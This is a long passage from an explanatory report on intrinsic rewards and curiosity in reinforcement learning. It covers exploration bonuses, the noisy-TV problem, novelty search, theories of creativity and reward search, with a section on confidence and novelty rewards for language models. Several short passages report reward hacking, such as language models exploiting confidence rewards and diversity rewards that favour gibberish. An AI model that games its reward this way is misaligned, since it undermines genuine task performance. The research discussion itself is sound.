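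In a video game, the agent seldom sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count would be 1. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with an estimate. A program learns how probable each screen is, given the screens it has seen so far. If the probability of a screen is $\rho$ before the program sees it once more and $\rho'$ afterwards, the estimated count, or pseudo-count, is

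$$\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

For example, if the probability rises from 0.0200 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is about 2, as if two of the last hundred screens had looked like this one. The probability of a very familiar screen would hardly change, so its pseudo-count would be large and its bonus small.

Other bonuses reward surprise. The agent trains a model, $f$, to predict what will follow from its current state and action, and its bonus is the squared error of the prediction:

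$$\text{bonus} = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ condenses the next screen into a shorter list of numbers. Without it, small irrelevant details can dominate the error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment. A neural network with random, fixed connections worked surprisingly well as $\phi$.

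Random network distillation also uses a fixed random network, $g$, but the agent doesn't have to predict the future. A second network, $\hat{g}$, learns to imitate the output of $g$ on the states the agent visits:

$$\text{bonus} = \lVert \hat{g}(s) - g(s) \rVert^2$$

The imitation is good for states like those $\hat{g}$ has trained on and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the error works as a measure of novelty.

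A bonus for learning progress depends on how much a prediction improves, not on how wrong it is. If $e_n$ is the error for some event before a new observation and $e_{n+1}$ is the error afterwards, then

$$\text{bonus} = e_n - e_{n+1}$$

Finally, empowerment measures how much influence the agent's actions have over what happens next. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* defines it as

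$$\max_{p(a \mid s)} \big[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures unpredictability. The first term is large when the agent can reach many different next states, $S'$. The second is small when each action, $A$, has a predictable result. If each action's result is fully predictable, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results. An agent in the middle of a grid that can move up, down, left or right has an empowerment of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, where two moves hit walls and leave it in place, it has $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Unlike the other bonuses, empowerment does not decline as a place becomes familiar.

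### The coin and the television

Suppose a screen shows a fair coin flip at every step, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. A predictor that always forecasts $p$ has an average squared error of $0.25 + (p - 0.5)^2$. The best forecast is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 on every flip, so its squared error is always 0.25.

An agent with a prediction-error bonus therefore gets 0.25 per step for watching the screen. With $\gamma = 0.99$, watching forever is worth $0.25/(1-0.99)$, or 25. If the designer weights the bonus by 0.01, watching is worth 0.25. A goal with a reward of 1 that is 200 steps away is worth $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13. Unless there are other bonuses along the way, the agent gets more reward by watching.

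Now suppose the agent gets a bonus for learning progress and starts with a forecast of 0.9. Its average error falls from 0.41 to 0.25 as the forecast approaches 0.5. The flips therefore give it a total bonus of about 0.16, after which watching the screen brings no further bonus.

The other formulas also end up giving little or no reward for watching the coin. After 1,000 flips the agent has seen each face about 500 times, so the visit-count bonus has fallen to about 0.045. Random network distillation only has to learn a fixed output for each of two pictures, and the agent's empowerment is zero because nothing it does affects the coin. Random static would be harder for visit counts, because each screen would be new.

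Burda and colleagues tested the problem in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward only for reaching the farthest one. Agents without a bonus never found the goal. Agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

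A similar trap arose by accident in Montezuma's Revenge. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a version of the game that sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. An agent given a bonus for prediction errors ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It could not predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary, so it kept earning the bonus.

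*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both this problem and the remedy of rewarding learning progress to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. But measuring learning progress in large systems takes a lot of computation, and some ways of measuring it bring the problem back. Suppose the agent gets a bonus for how much its forecast of a coin flip changes, and each flip moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the result. From 0.5, the next flip will move the forecast to 0.55 or 0.45, and every later flip will move it again, so the agent will keep getting a bonus for learning even though it is learning nothing.

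*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a simple test of this kind of difficulty. Each action gave the agent a new reading of a different quantity, and some settings included quantities that were impossible to predict. Simple rewards for the amount of learning worked well if each predictor made larger adjustments when progress was possible and smaller ones when it was not. So whether an intrinsic reward works depends partly on the learner, as in the optimal reward equation.

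### Playing without a score

Burda and colleagues also ran agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with no reward except a prediction-error bonus. They used the game scores only to see what the agents had learned. With the better of two versions of $\phi$, the curious agents scored more than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with the same kind of bonus discovered 11 levels.

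The agents also learned to stay alive, without any reward for doing so. The experimenters had removed the signal that a game was over, so death only sent the agent back to the beginning. The agent had seen the beginning many times and could predict it well, so it earned little bonus there. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, losing the last life restores the full wall. The pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on, so the agent earned more by staying alive.

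Results from games may overstate how useful curiosity is, though. Burda and colleagues point out that designers build games so that players who seek new things make progress, and that curious agents did worse than random ones in some games. A bonus for surprise would be less reliable in environments without this design.

### What became of the Atari records

Before 2016, most published agents averaged close to zero points in Montezuma's Revenge and explored few of the 24 rooms on the first level. Bellemare and colleagues' agent, with its pseudo-count bonus, consistently got through 15 rooms, and one run reached 6,600 points. Two years later, random network distillation averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Its best agent often found 22 of the rooms.

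Once that agent had collected all the points it reliably could, it tended to do dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest it did this because such moments are hard to reach and so stayed rare in its experience. The agent was also poor at planning ahead. To finish the first level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on doors that are easier to find. The bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agent found this strategy only occasionally, by chance.

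Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested several bonuses separately on the same agent, training each version for 200 million frames. The bonuses helped in Montezuma's Revenge, but in five of six hard games they worked no better than having the agent occasionally act at random. In easier games they usually lowered the score. This suggests that much of the earlier progress had come from better learning algorithms rather than from the bonuses. The comparison was not entirely fair to random network distillation, because it left out some techniques from the original paper and trained for about a tenth as long.

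Ecoffet and colleagues then outperformed the bonus-based methods with Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It returns to a promising one, often by restoring a saved copy of the game, before exploring further. Once this search has found good routes, a separate learner practises them until it can cope with random disturbances.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye |
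|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (Burda and colleagues) | 2,497 | 0 | 105 |
| Prediction error (Burda and colleagues) | 400 | 0 | 33 |
| Random network distillation (Burda and colleagues) | 8,152 | −3 | 8,666 |
| Go-Explore (Ecoffet and colleagues) | 43,791 | 6,954 | 95,756 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | 69,571 |

Go-Explore averaged 1.7 million points in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million, when given extra information about the game, such as the character's position and room number. The method still uses novelty, but to decide what to store rather than as a reward.

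Ecoffet and colleagues also compared Go-Explore with a visit-count bonus on a simulated robot arm, which got a task reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Both methods used the same description of the arm's situation. The agent with the bonus never found the reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. The researchers think this agent failed to get back to promising situations because it kept exploring on the way. After practice, Go-Explore succeeded in 99% of trials.

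Recent work has returned to intrinsic reward but now uses it to train individual skills. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes an agent called Wayfarer that learns to recognise features of a game that change slowly. For each feature, it then learns one skill that raises it and another that lowers it. The reward for a skill that raises feature $u$ is $u(\text{later}) - u(\text{earlier})$. A separate part of the agent learns from the game score alone and decides when to use each skill.

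Among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, Wayfarer has the best results on a set of ten hard Atari games, with the largest gains in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its intrinsic reward has a version of the television problem, because a countdown timer also changes slowly, whatever the agent does. Lintunen and Machado therefore train the agent to focus on features that help it work out which action it took. The intrinsic rewards train only the skills, so they don't compete directly with the score the way a bonus added to it does.

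### Variety as the aim

In all these experiments with a task, exploring is a means to some other reward. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) makes exploring the goal. Under its maximum occupancy principle, an agent seeks only to vary its actions and states over the long run. It eats and avoids danger because it must stay alive to do so, whereas an agent with a homeostatic reward would eat to restore its body's balance.

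At each step, the agent's expected reward is

$$\alpha H(A \mid s) + \beta H(S' \mid s, A)$$

The first entropy is high when the agent's choice of action is hard to predict, and the second is high when the result of that action is hard to predict. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each entropy counts. In this report's terms, the formula is an intrinsic reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe their approach as abandoning reward maximisation, but by "reward" they mean external reward.

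To see how this reward leads to survival, let $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and suppose a living agent always has nine possible moves. If it picks among them evenly, it gets $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, per step. A dead agent can only stay dead, so it gets $\ln 1 = 0$ per step. Now suppose the agent has enough energy for ten steps and food is ten steps away. If it wanders until it starves, it collects a discounted total of about 21. If it walks straight to the food, it collects nothing on the way, but a long life of free movement afterwards is worth up to about 199, so it chooses the food.

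In a world of four rooms, each with some food, the simulated agents explored all the rooms, but when their energy was low they headed for food with little or no variation. Agents rewarded for food spent most of their time near one source, and agents that moved at random died early. In another world, a simulated mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. It often teased the cat and led it around an obstacle to clear the way, going clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for staying alive used the same trick but went clockwise about 90% of the time.

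One cart balancing a pole swung it from side to side, while another, rewarded for survival, held it nearly upright. A four-legged robot in a physics simulator learned to walk, jump and spin. Agents that maximized empowerment were much more predictable. In an environment with four rooms, they alternated between the food and the middle of a room, where they could reach the most places.

The principle is also subject to the noisy-television problem. When actions in one room had random results, agents with a positive $\beta$ could be drawn to that room. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there, because they could not reliably get food where their movements were random. In the pole experiment, a preference for unpredictable results could significantly shorten the agent's life.

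These results refute one version of the claim that exploration must come from survival. An agent can explore without having survival as an aim, and it can try to survive because it wants to keep exploring. So we can't tell from watching a hungry animal go to food whether it values survival or exploration for its own sake.

The simulations do not contradict the claim that evolution turned survival into a drive to explore, but they do not test it either. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues wrote the reward by hand, along with the rules for energy and death, so the experiments do not explain why any animal would seek variety. Even if selection favoured seeking variety, it would probably have had to add other drives, because variety alone gives an animal no particular reason to reproduce. The experiments also don't show that variety-seeking agents live longer, because the experimenters made the comparison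 agents act at random just often enough to match the variety-seeking agents' lifespans.

### Curiosity in language models

Large language models learn to solve problems partly through a reward as sparse as the one in the maze. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program then checks the final answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the intermediate steps get no reward of their own and that the model explores mainly by choosing tokens at random.

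Several research groups have added exploration bonuses to this training. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses two. One is based on perplexity, which is high when the model gave its answer a low probability. The other is larger when several estimates of how well an answer will do disagree. According to the paper's analysis, the perplexity bonus discourages confident mistakes and encourages variety among correct answers. The paper also connects the disagreement bonus to visit counts.

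A language model can always produce unusual text, much as the agent in the maze could always switch the channel, so a novelty bonus needs protection against exploitation. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards differences among a group of answers to the same problem. It uses a potential-based bonus, meant to leave the best policy unchanged, and simple safeguards against reward hacking. In *Navigate the Unknown* (2025), the training program adds the bonus only after scoring each answer relative to the others, so that novelty doesn't distort the comparison.

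### Rewarding confidence

Other researchers have tried to do without a checker by rewarding the model's confidence in its own answers. They also call this an intrinsic reward, but it works against curiosity, because the model gets more reward for what it already finds likely. One version, with $T$ tokens in the answer and $p_t$ for the model's probabilities at token $t$, is

$$\text{reward} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

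If the model gives two candidate tokens a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit and that position contributes −1 to the sum. If it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits and the contribution is about −0.08. The reward rises by the same amount whether the favoured token is right or wrong.

Rewarding a model's confidence can still help, because models are often more confident when they are right. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, a system that uses the model's confidence as its only reward. But *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, warns that confidence that doesn't match accuracy can reinforce errors. *Know When to Explore* (2025) reports that its confidence signal was prone to reward hacking in early experiments. It addressed this by rescaling confidence within each group of answers, so that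 the model could not gain by producing extreme probabilities.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) combines a main reward, based on signs of consistency between different lines of reasoning, with a curiosity reward for less probable steps. It adds the curiosity reward because a model's answers may become more alike during training, which would leave little to compare.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of confidence rewards. They trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 programming problems, comparing four confidence rewards with the usual reward for passing tests. One confidence reward raised the model's score on a coding benchmark to 16.6% by step 30, while the usual reward reached 15.4% at step 100. But scores under all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and the worst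 had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

The confidence rewards led the models to give shorter answers, which make high confidence easier to reach. Answers averaged about 7,300 tokens at step 10 but only 731 to 1,049 by step 100, with much less reasoning and more repetition. With the usual reward, they were still about 5,300 tokens long. The confidence rewards also seem to have narrowed the range of solutions. Under one of them, the model solved 76.7% of the problems from a mathematics competition at least once in 32 attempts at step 80, but only 60.0% at step 105.

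Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding confidence first, then switching to the reward for passing tests. This did not significantly improve on using the tests from the start. They recommend getting rewards that can be checked, or using confidence only early in training. Their study covers one small model, though they cite earlier reports of similar failures in mathematics. It is good evidence against rewarding confidence for long, but it doesn't test novelty bonuses, which push in the opposite direction.

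### Curiosity that ends

People are often curious about a particular piece of missing information, and that curiosity ends when they find it. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a reader who cannot put a novel down. After finishing it, the reader does not start it again but goes back to the bookshop for another. The reader also comes to like the bookshop, as the child in the village came to like the blue gate. Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with these properties in a small grid world, but they argue that research on machine curiosity has not yet explored them well.

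The bonuses above reward signs that usually accompany useful exploration, such as rarity, surprise or control, rather than answers to a specific question. The agent can often collect these rewards without exploring usefully. A prediction-error bonus can keep it watching a television, random network distillation can make it play with skulls, and empowerment can keep it in the middle of a room. A formula can clearly reward exploration directly, without including survival. But evolution selects against such flaws, because an animal that watched coin flips until it starved would leave no offspring, while flaws in a hand-written bonus remain until a designer notices them.

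## Creativity, its disputed origin and the attempts to reward it in machines

A child who walks down an unfamiliar lane and finds a fig tree has explored. If the ripest figs are out of reach and the child ties a hook to a stick to pull the branches down, the child has also created something.

Creativity means making things that are both new and valued. Novaes and Natividade (2023) use similar criteria, originality and effectiveness, in *The sexual selection of creativity*, a review of how creativity evolved. A random scribble is new but worthless, and an exact copy of a good drawing has some value but isn't new. Exploration bonuses reward only novelty, because an agent can calculate from its own experience how unfamiliar something is, while its value depends on what it is for or who is looking at it.

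### Four accounts of why people create

The simplest account is that creating helped people survive. Crows and chimpanzees modify twigs to make better tools, and humans made handaxes and clothes that helped them get food and live in more places. Selection could have favoured a liking for making things for the same reasons it could have favoured a liking for exploring. *Enhanced Originality of Ideas in Women During Ovulation*, which is mainly about courtship, also accepts that creativity probably gave people new ways to survive. But this account doesn't easily explain cave paintings and guitar solos, which take time and energy and don't provide food.

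Charles Darwin proposed that creative displays attract mates, an idea the psychologist Geoffrey Miller later developed. A peacock's tail takes a lot of energy to grow, so a splendid one indicates a healthy male. Music, wit and art may similarly indicate a healthy brain. If people who preferred creative partners had healthier children, the preference and the drive to create would spread.

Some evidence fits the idea that creativity evolved because it attracted mates. Novaes and Natividade cite studies in the United States, Brazil, China, India and Singapore in which people wanted creative partners. In another study, more successful male artists had more sexual partners than less successful ones, but this did not hold for women. *Evolution of Artistic and Athletic Propensities* describes an experiment in which women tended to accept a man's friend request on a social network when his picture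 showed him holding a guitar.

Other evidence does not support the idea that creativity evolved because it attracted mates. *Did sexual selection shape human music?* (Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, 2014) tested the prediction that skilled musicians have more success with mates. Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All* reports that the study found little support for this among 11,543 Swedish twins, and that the more musical twins did worse on some measures. In Meru, Kenya, people did not find creativity particularly attractive, and those with more creative potential had fewer children. However, Novaes and Natividade list a finding that men with greater musical achievement had more children. None of these findings settles what happened among our ancestors, who lived without contraception or recorded music.

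The prediction about sex differences is weaker still. Novaes and Natividade count a difference between the sexes as support for sexual selection, and their list of supporting studies includes some in which women did better and some in which men did. The prediction isn't much of a test if either result would confirm it. They do not claim that mate choice was the only cause of creativity, and they allow that creativity may have begun as an aid to survival before mate choice exaggerated it.

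On a third account, art is a by-product. The psychologist Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake" in his 1997 book *How the Mind Works*. People like cheesecake because they evolved to like fat and sugar, and music might similarly stimulate abilities that evolved for language and for making sense of sounds. An advantage of this account is that it doesn't require musicians to have had more children, for which the evidence is mixed. It has more difficulty explaining why the pleasure seems so specific to people. Many animals can learn to tell different kinds of human art apart, but few find it as rewarding as people do, so good perception alone does not seem to explain the pleasure.

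Finally, creating may be mainly a product of culture. People learn from others which things are worth making, and tastes differ greatly between societies. One study in Novaes and Natividade's review found that shared family environment almost always affected creativity more than genes did. But other studies found large genetic effects, and AZoLifeSciences' *Genetic Study Reveals Heritable Basis for Music Enjoyment* (2025) reports that enjoyment of music was partly heritable in a study of more than 9,000 twins. Heritability shows only that genes contribute to the differences between people, so it is compatible with all four accounts, though it counts against the extreme view that culture explains everything.

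The evidence on creativity is much weaker than the evidence on exploration. Researchers could test whether light was rewarding to animals that had never seen it, but nobody could raise children without praise, pictures or music to see whether they would still draw. Most of the evidence consists of correlations among living people. Researchers often measure creativity by counting the unusual answers someone gives to an open question, and that count is not always clearly related to what the person goes on to create.

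The best-supported part of the case for a drive to create is that people find creating rewarding in itself. Children begin to draw and dance early and without training, and offering them a reward can make their work less creative. But the drive to explore and play could also explain this, so it is not good evidence for a separate drive to create.

### Reward for a shorter description

If the same drive lies behind exploring and creating, one formula might describe both. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed one. His learner stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. When it finds one, its reward is the number of bits it has saved:

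$$\text{reward} = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Here $h$ is the history of observations, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the learner's methods of describing that history before and after learning, and $C$ is the length of the description in bits. The learner has to apply both methods to the same history, or the extra bits needed to describe each new observation would count as negative progress.

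Suppose someone hears 64 notes, each either high or low. Storing them one by one takes 64 bits. The listener then notices that the tune is an eight-note phrase played eight times. The phrase takes 8 bits and the instruction to repeat it takes, say, 10, so the description shrinks to 18 bits and the reward is the 46 bits saved. Hearing the tune again earns no reward, because there is nothing more to save. Hearing 64 random notes also earns none, because they have no shorter description.

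This is a version of the bonus for learning progress, calculated over the learner's whole history instead of a single event. Schmidhuber identifies beauty with a short description and interest with the rate at which the description shortens. A song can therefore remain beautiful after it has become boring. It also follows that people should choose songs neither too familiar nor too strange, and that what counts as too strange depends on what they already know. He thinks this is why people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like it more than people who haven't.

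The same reward would also apply to creating things. A physicist designs an experiment to produce data that a still-unknown law can compress, and an artist combines familiar things to reveal a hidden regularity. Like Pinker, Schmidhuber regards art as a by-product, but he traces it to curiosity.

Researchers have tested parts of the theory. Schmidhuber reports that in his group's early experiments with artificial agents, curiosity rewards could speed up the collection of ordinary task rewards. Baldi and Itti showed in 2005 that a related measure, how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs, explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches. Schmidhuber also proposed asking people to rate their enjoyment while they learned to predict a sequence, to see whether enjoyment peaked when they were improving fastest. *Subjective functions* (Gershman,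 2025) cites several later experiments that come close to this, in which adults, and in one case four-year-olds, preferred tasks on which they were getting better.

These results support a reward for learning progress, but they do not show that people enjoy a symphony or a joke because they learn to encode it in fewer bits. Schmidhuber offered mainly examples for that claim. The theory has no separate term for value, so a pattern that only its maker could detect would earn the maker a full reward. It also does not explain how the drive evolved. Schmidhuber assumes that the drive should be built in because this saves a limited learner from having to learn for itself that curiosity is useful, and he sets aside cases in which curiosity is harmful.

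### Breeding from whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, applied novelty to the outer search instead of the individual's lifetime. They evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. Programs of this kind normally breed from the robots that finish closest to the goal. Novelty search breeds from the robots whose behaviour is least like anything seen before:

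$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's behaviour and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. In the maze, "behaviour" meant only the robot's final position. A robot scored low if it stopped in a crowded corner and high if it stopped where no other robot had, even if that was farther from the goal.

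| Maze | Solved when breeding for novelty | Solved when breeding for closeness to the goal | Solved when breeding at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the search that aimed at the goal. The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal, and a robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. Many of the robots bred for closeness ended up in the dead ends. Lehman and Stanley found a similar but smaller advantage for novelty search with two-legged robots, which walked 4.0 metres on average when bred for novelty and 2.9 metres when bred for distance. One reason is that breeding for distance favours robots that fall a long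 way forwards over robots that clumsily attempt a step.

The last line of the table shows when ignoring the objective fails, although aiming at the goal also failed in that open maze. With two walls gone, a robot could leave the maze and keep stopping somewhere new in the empty space outside, without learning anything about corridors. In the closed maze, the walls had limited novelty to behaviour that was at least somewhat useful. Lehman and Stanley also expect problems with tasks that have no such limits, such as classifying patterns, and they note that novelty search does not tend to refine a solution once it finds one. They did not conclude that novelty is the better target in general.

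They also found no evidence that natural evolution explicitly searches for novelty. An animal that lives in a new way may escape competition, and in some species rare-looking individuals attract more mates, but these animals still have to survive and reproduce.

People can also supply the missing value through their own judgment. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley ask whether fixing an objective in advance does hidden harm. They point to Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like and rejecting the dull ones, without needing a final picture in mind.

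Rewarding a language model for original writing can encourage nonsense, because the model can always produce nonsense that is new. The diversity reward described in the previous section applied to reasoning problems, where answers can be right or wrong. A story has no correct answer, so a judge has to rate its quality, and the designer has to combine that rating with the reward for being different. Suppose a model writes four stories for one prompt. Three are nearly identical and rated 0.5, and the fourth is gibberish rated 0.05. If difference is measured from 0 to 1, the gibberish has an average difference of 1 from the other stories, while each ordinary story has an average of about 0.33. Adding rating and difference gives the gibberish 1.05 and each ordinary story 0.83, so the gibberish earns more. Multiplying them gives the gibberish 0.05 and each ordinary story 0.17, which removes its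 advantage. The model can still gain by writing strange things that the judge overrates, which would be reward hacking.

### Goals written by a language model

In novelty search, people still decide what counts as a difference. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) describes a system developed at Google DeepMind that invents the goals too. A language model writes reward functions as short programs. For each reward function, the system trains a separate policy from scratch on that reward alone, then scores every policy under every reward in the population.

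A reward function and its policy are kept only if the policy scores higher under that reward than every other policy in the population and higher than random behaviour. Suppose a policy trained to lay out cards in ascending order averages 6 points under its own reward. If a policy trained on a harder card game averages 8 points under that same reward, the rule removes the first policy and its reward. The rule therefore removes goals that are impossible to learn in the time available and goals that another policy already achieves better.

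One language model, the Planner, uses the scores and the survivors to decide how many new rewards to create, and describes each in words. It is instructed to propose something radically different if the policies are becoming too alike. A second model, the Mutator, turns the descriptions into code.

Bolouri and colleagues ran the system in a card-handling world with no built-in aim and in simulations of a cart with a pole, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "cheetah". They compared it with a version without the Planner and with one that wrote every reward from scratch, without using the survivors. Their measure of diversity is 0 if all the policies have the same pattern of scores and 1 if no two policies score under the same reward.

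| Diversity of the final population | Habitats | Without the Planner | Every reward written afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cart and pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cheetah | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The policies were about as good at their own goals as those from the version without a Planner. Some cheetahs crawled on their bellies and others jumped on the spot. The card rewards became more elaborate over time, from requiring three cards in ascending order to also requiring equal gaps between them. In one run, a policy trained on an arithmetic goal eliminated the specialists in several simpler games by beating them at those games. Variety then shrank until the system came up with goals based on prime numbers and divisibility.

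One of the most striking results, a cheetah that gallops backwards, is less inventive than it looks. The paper says that no one had specified a target behaviour, but the description of the cheetah's world given to the language models included "running backward" as an example of a possible objective. The hopper's description similarly suggested hopping as high as possible, and one of the evolved hoppers does that. Diversity also depends heavily on the choice of language model. In the card world, Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.80, which was 62% higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110% higher than the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Much of the variety probably comes from what the models learned from human writing.

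The researchers also tested whether the evolved policies were useful for ten card tasks that they had set aside before evolution began. They froze 15 surviving policies and trained a new policy only to choose which of them should act at each step. They compared it with a policy that learned each task from scratch over 20,000 games, counting a tie as half a win. The chooser had a win rate of 47% after 5,000 games of training and 62% after 10,000. The win rate after 10,000 games was 53% for policies from the version without a Planner and 47% for policies from rewards written afresh.

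This is evidence that the policies are reusable, but the advantage is modest. On five of the ten tasks, the chooser and the policy trained from scratch tied at the top score of 10 in every run. On building a full house, the policy trained from scratch was clearly better. Several of the tasks also resemble goals that had evolved, such as putting two equal cards around a different one. The comparison also leaves out the training needed to evolve the policies. Training the 15 policies took 300,000 games, not counting those used for policies that died out, so the method would save training overall only if the policies were reused on many tasks.

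All four worlds are also small simulations, and each result in the table comes from only three runs, which varied a lot. In the card world, the standard deviation was 0.20 for Habitats and 0.27 for the version without a Planner, so the difference between them could be partly luck. Each method's diversity is measured under the rewards that method invented, so the test on ten tasks is the fairer comparison.

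Survival in Habitats bears little resemblance to survival in nature, since no agent has to eat and goals persist because a policy can master them, whether or not they are useful. The system therefore searches for goals that are new and learnable. This is closer to creativity than searching for novelty alone, but nobody checks whether the goals are worth achieving.

### Agents that choose their own goals

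In Habitats, each policy still has one goal for life, whereas people keep setting themselves new goals, some of them quite arbitrary. Gershman gives the example of Bruce Masters, who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. He also describes an experiment where children could reach some pencils on a wall easily but had to jump for others. Most children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump.

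Gershman calls a rule by which an agent chooses its own goals a subjective function. The one he proposes is expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the errors that temporal-difference learning will produce while the agent pursues a goal. The later estimates in this sum cancel, which leaves

$$U = V - \hat{V}$$

where $V$ is the return the agent would really get by pursuing the goal and $\hat{V}$ is what it currently expects. If a goal is worth 0.8 and the agent expects 0.3, its appeal is 0.5. A goal that the agent has fully mastered has an appeal of 0, because the agent expects exactly what it will get, and so does a goal that it correctly regards as hopeless. An overrated goal has a negative appeal. The agent should therefore move on once it succeeds.

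For any one goal, this is the ordinary reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the agent's estimate as the potential, so the best way to reach the goal stays the same and only the choice between goals changes. This fits the children's behaviour, since they had no practical reason to jump but still jumped towards the pencil.

An agent that chooses its own rewards might declare everything rewarding. Gershman points out that it would gain nothing under his rule, because it would soon expect the reward and the prediction errors would vanish. The agent could instead learn slowly to keep getting pleasant surprises, so he also gives some weight to $V$ itself, which slow learning would reduce.

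The paper contains no experiments with such an agent, and Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. The main difficulty is that the agent has to predict how far a goal will exceed its expectations. If it could do that accurately, it should already have raised its expectations. It might instead use its experience with similar goals to estimate how quickly it will improve, but then the reward would again be a form of learning progress.

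## Experiments with reward functions found by search

Habitats used a language model to write rewards for goals that nobody had chosen in advance. More often, a designer already knows what counts as success and wants a reward function that helps an agent learn to achieve it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% considered their rewards suboptimal. An automatic search can do this trial and error instead, much as selection did for animals.

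### One loop and three ways to run it

The loop consists of the two nested searches in the optimal reward equation, but a designer's measure of success, $F$, replaces fitness. For a robot hand, $F$ might be how often it opens a door. The outer search proposes a reward function, and a learner trains on it, usually from scratch. A program then scores the learner by $F$, ignoring the reward it collected.

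The simplest outer process is evolutionary search, which keeps the reward functions with the best scores and tries altered copies of them. Researchers can use it without knowing how the learner works, but each new candidate requires another round of training.

A search can make more progress in each round if the learner changes its policy in small steps that a program can calculate. Suppose raising the reward for picking up a key by 0.1 would increase the learner's chance of picking up the key by 2 percentage points after its next step, and each percentage point adds 0.05 to the task score. The higher reward would then add 0.1 to the score, so the program raises it. Researchers call the change in score per unit of change in the reward a meta-gradient.

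A language model can also propose reward functions. Given a description of the task, it writes a reward function as a program, then revises the program based on the training results. A revision can add or remove whole terms as well as adjust numbers.

### Evolving small programs

Singh and colleagues found that a dislike of thirst was useful by checking 3,240 reward functions one by one. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used the same world of food and water but evolved the reward functions as small programs with the same two inputs, hunger and thirst. Agents with the best evolved program ate more than agents with the best of the 3,240 reward functions, because evolution could fine-tune numbers that Singh and colleagues had varied only in coarse steps.

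Niekum also gave the programs two or four irrelevant inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4. Four of these inputs multiply the number of distinct situations by 625, but they slowed progress relatively little. Evolution can therefore sometimes find the relevant inputs among several irrelevant ones, though these were early results from one small world.

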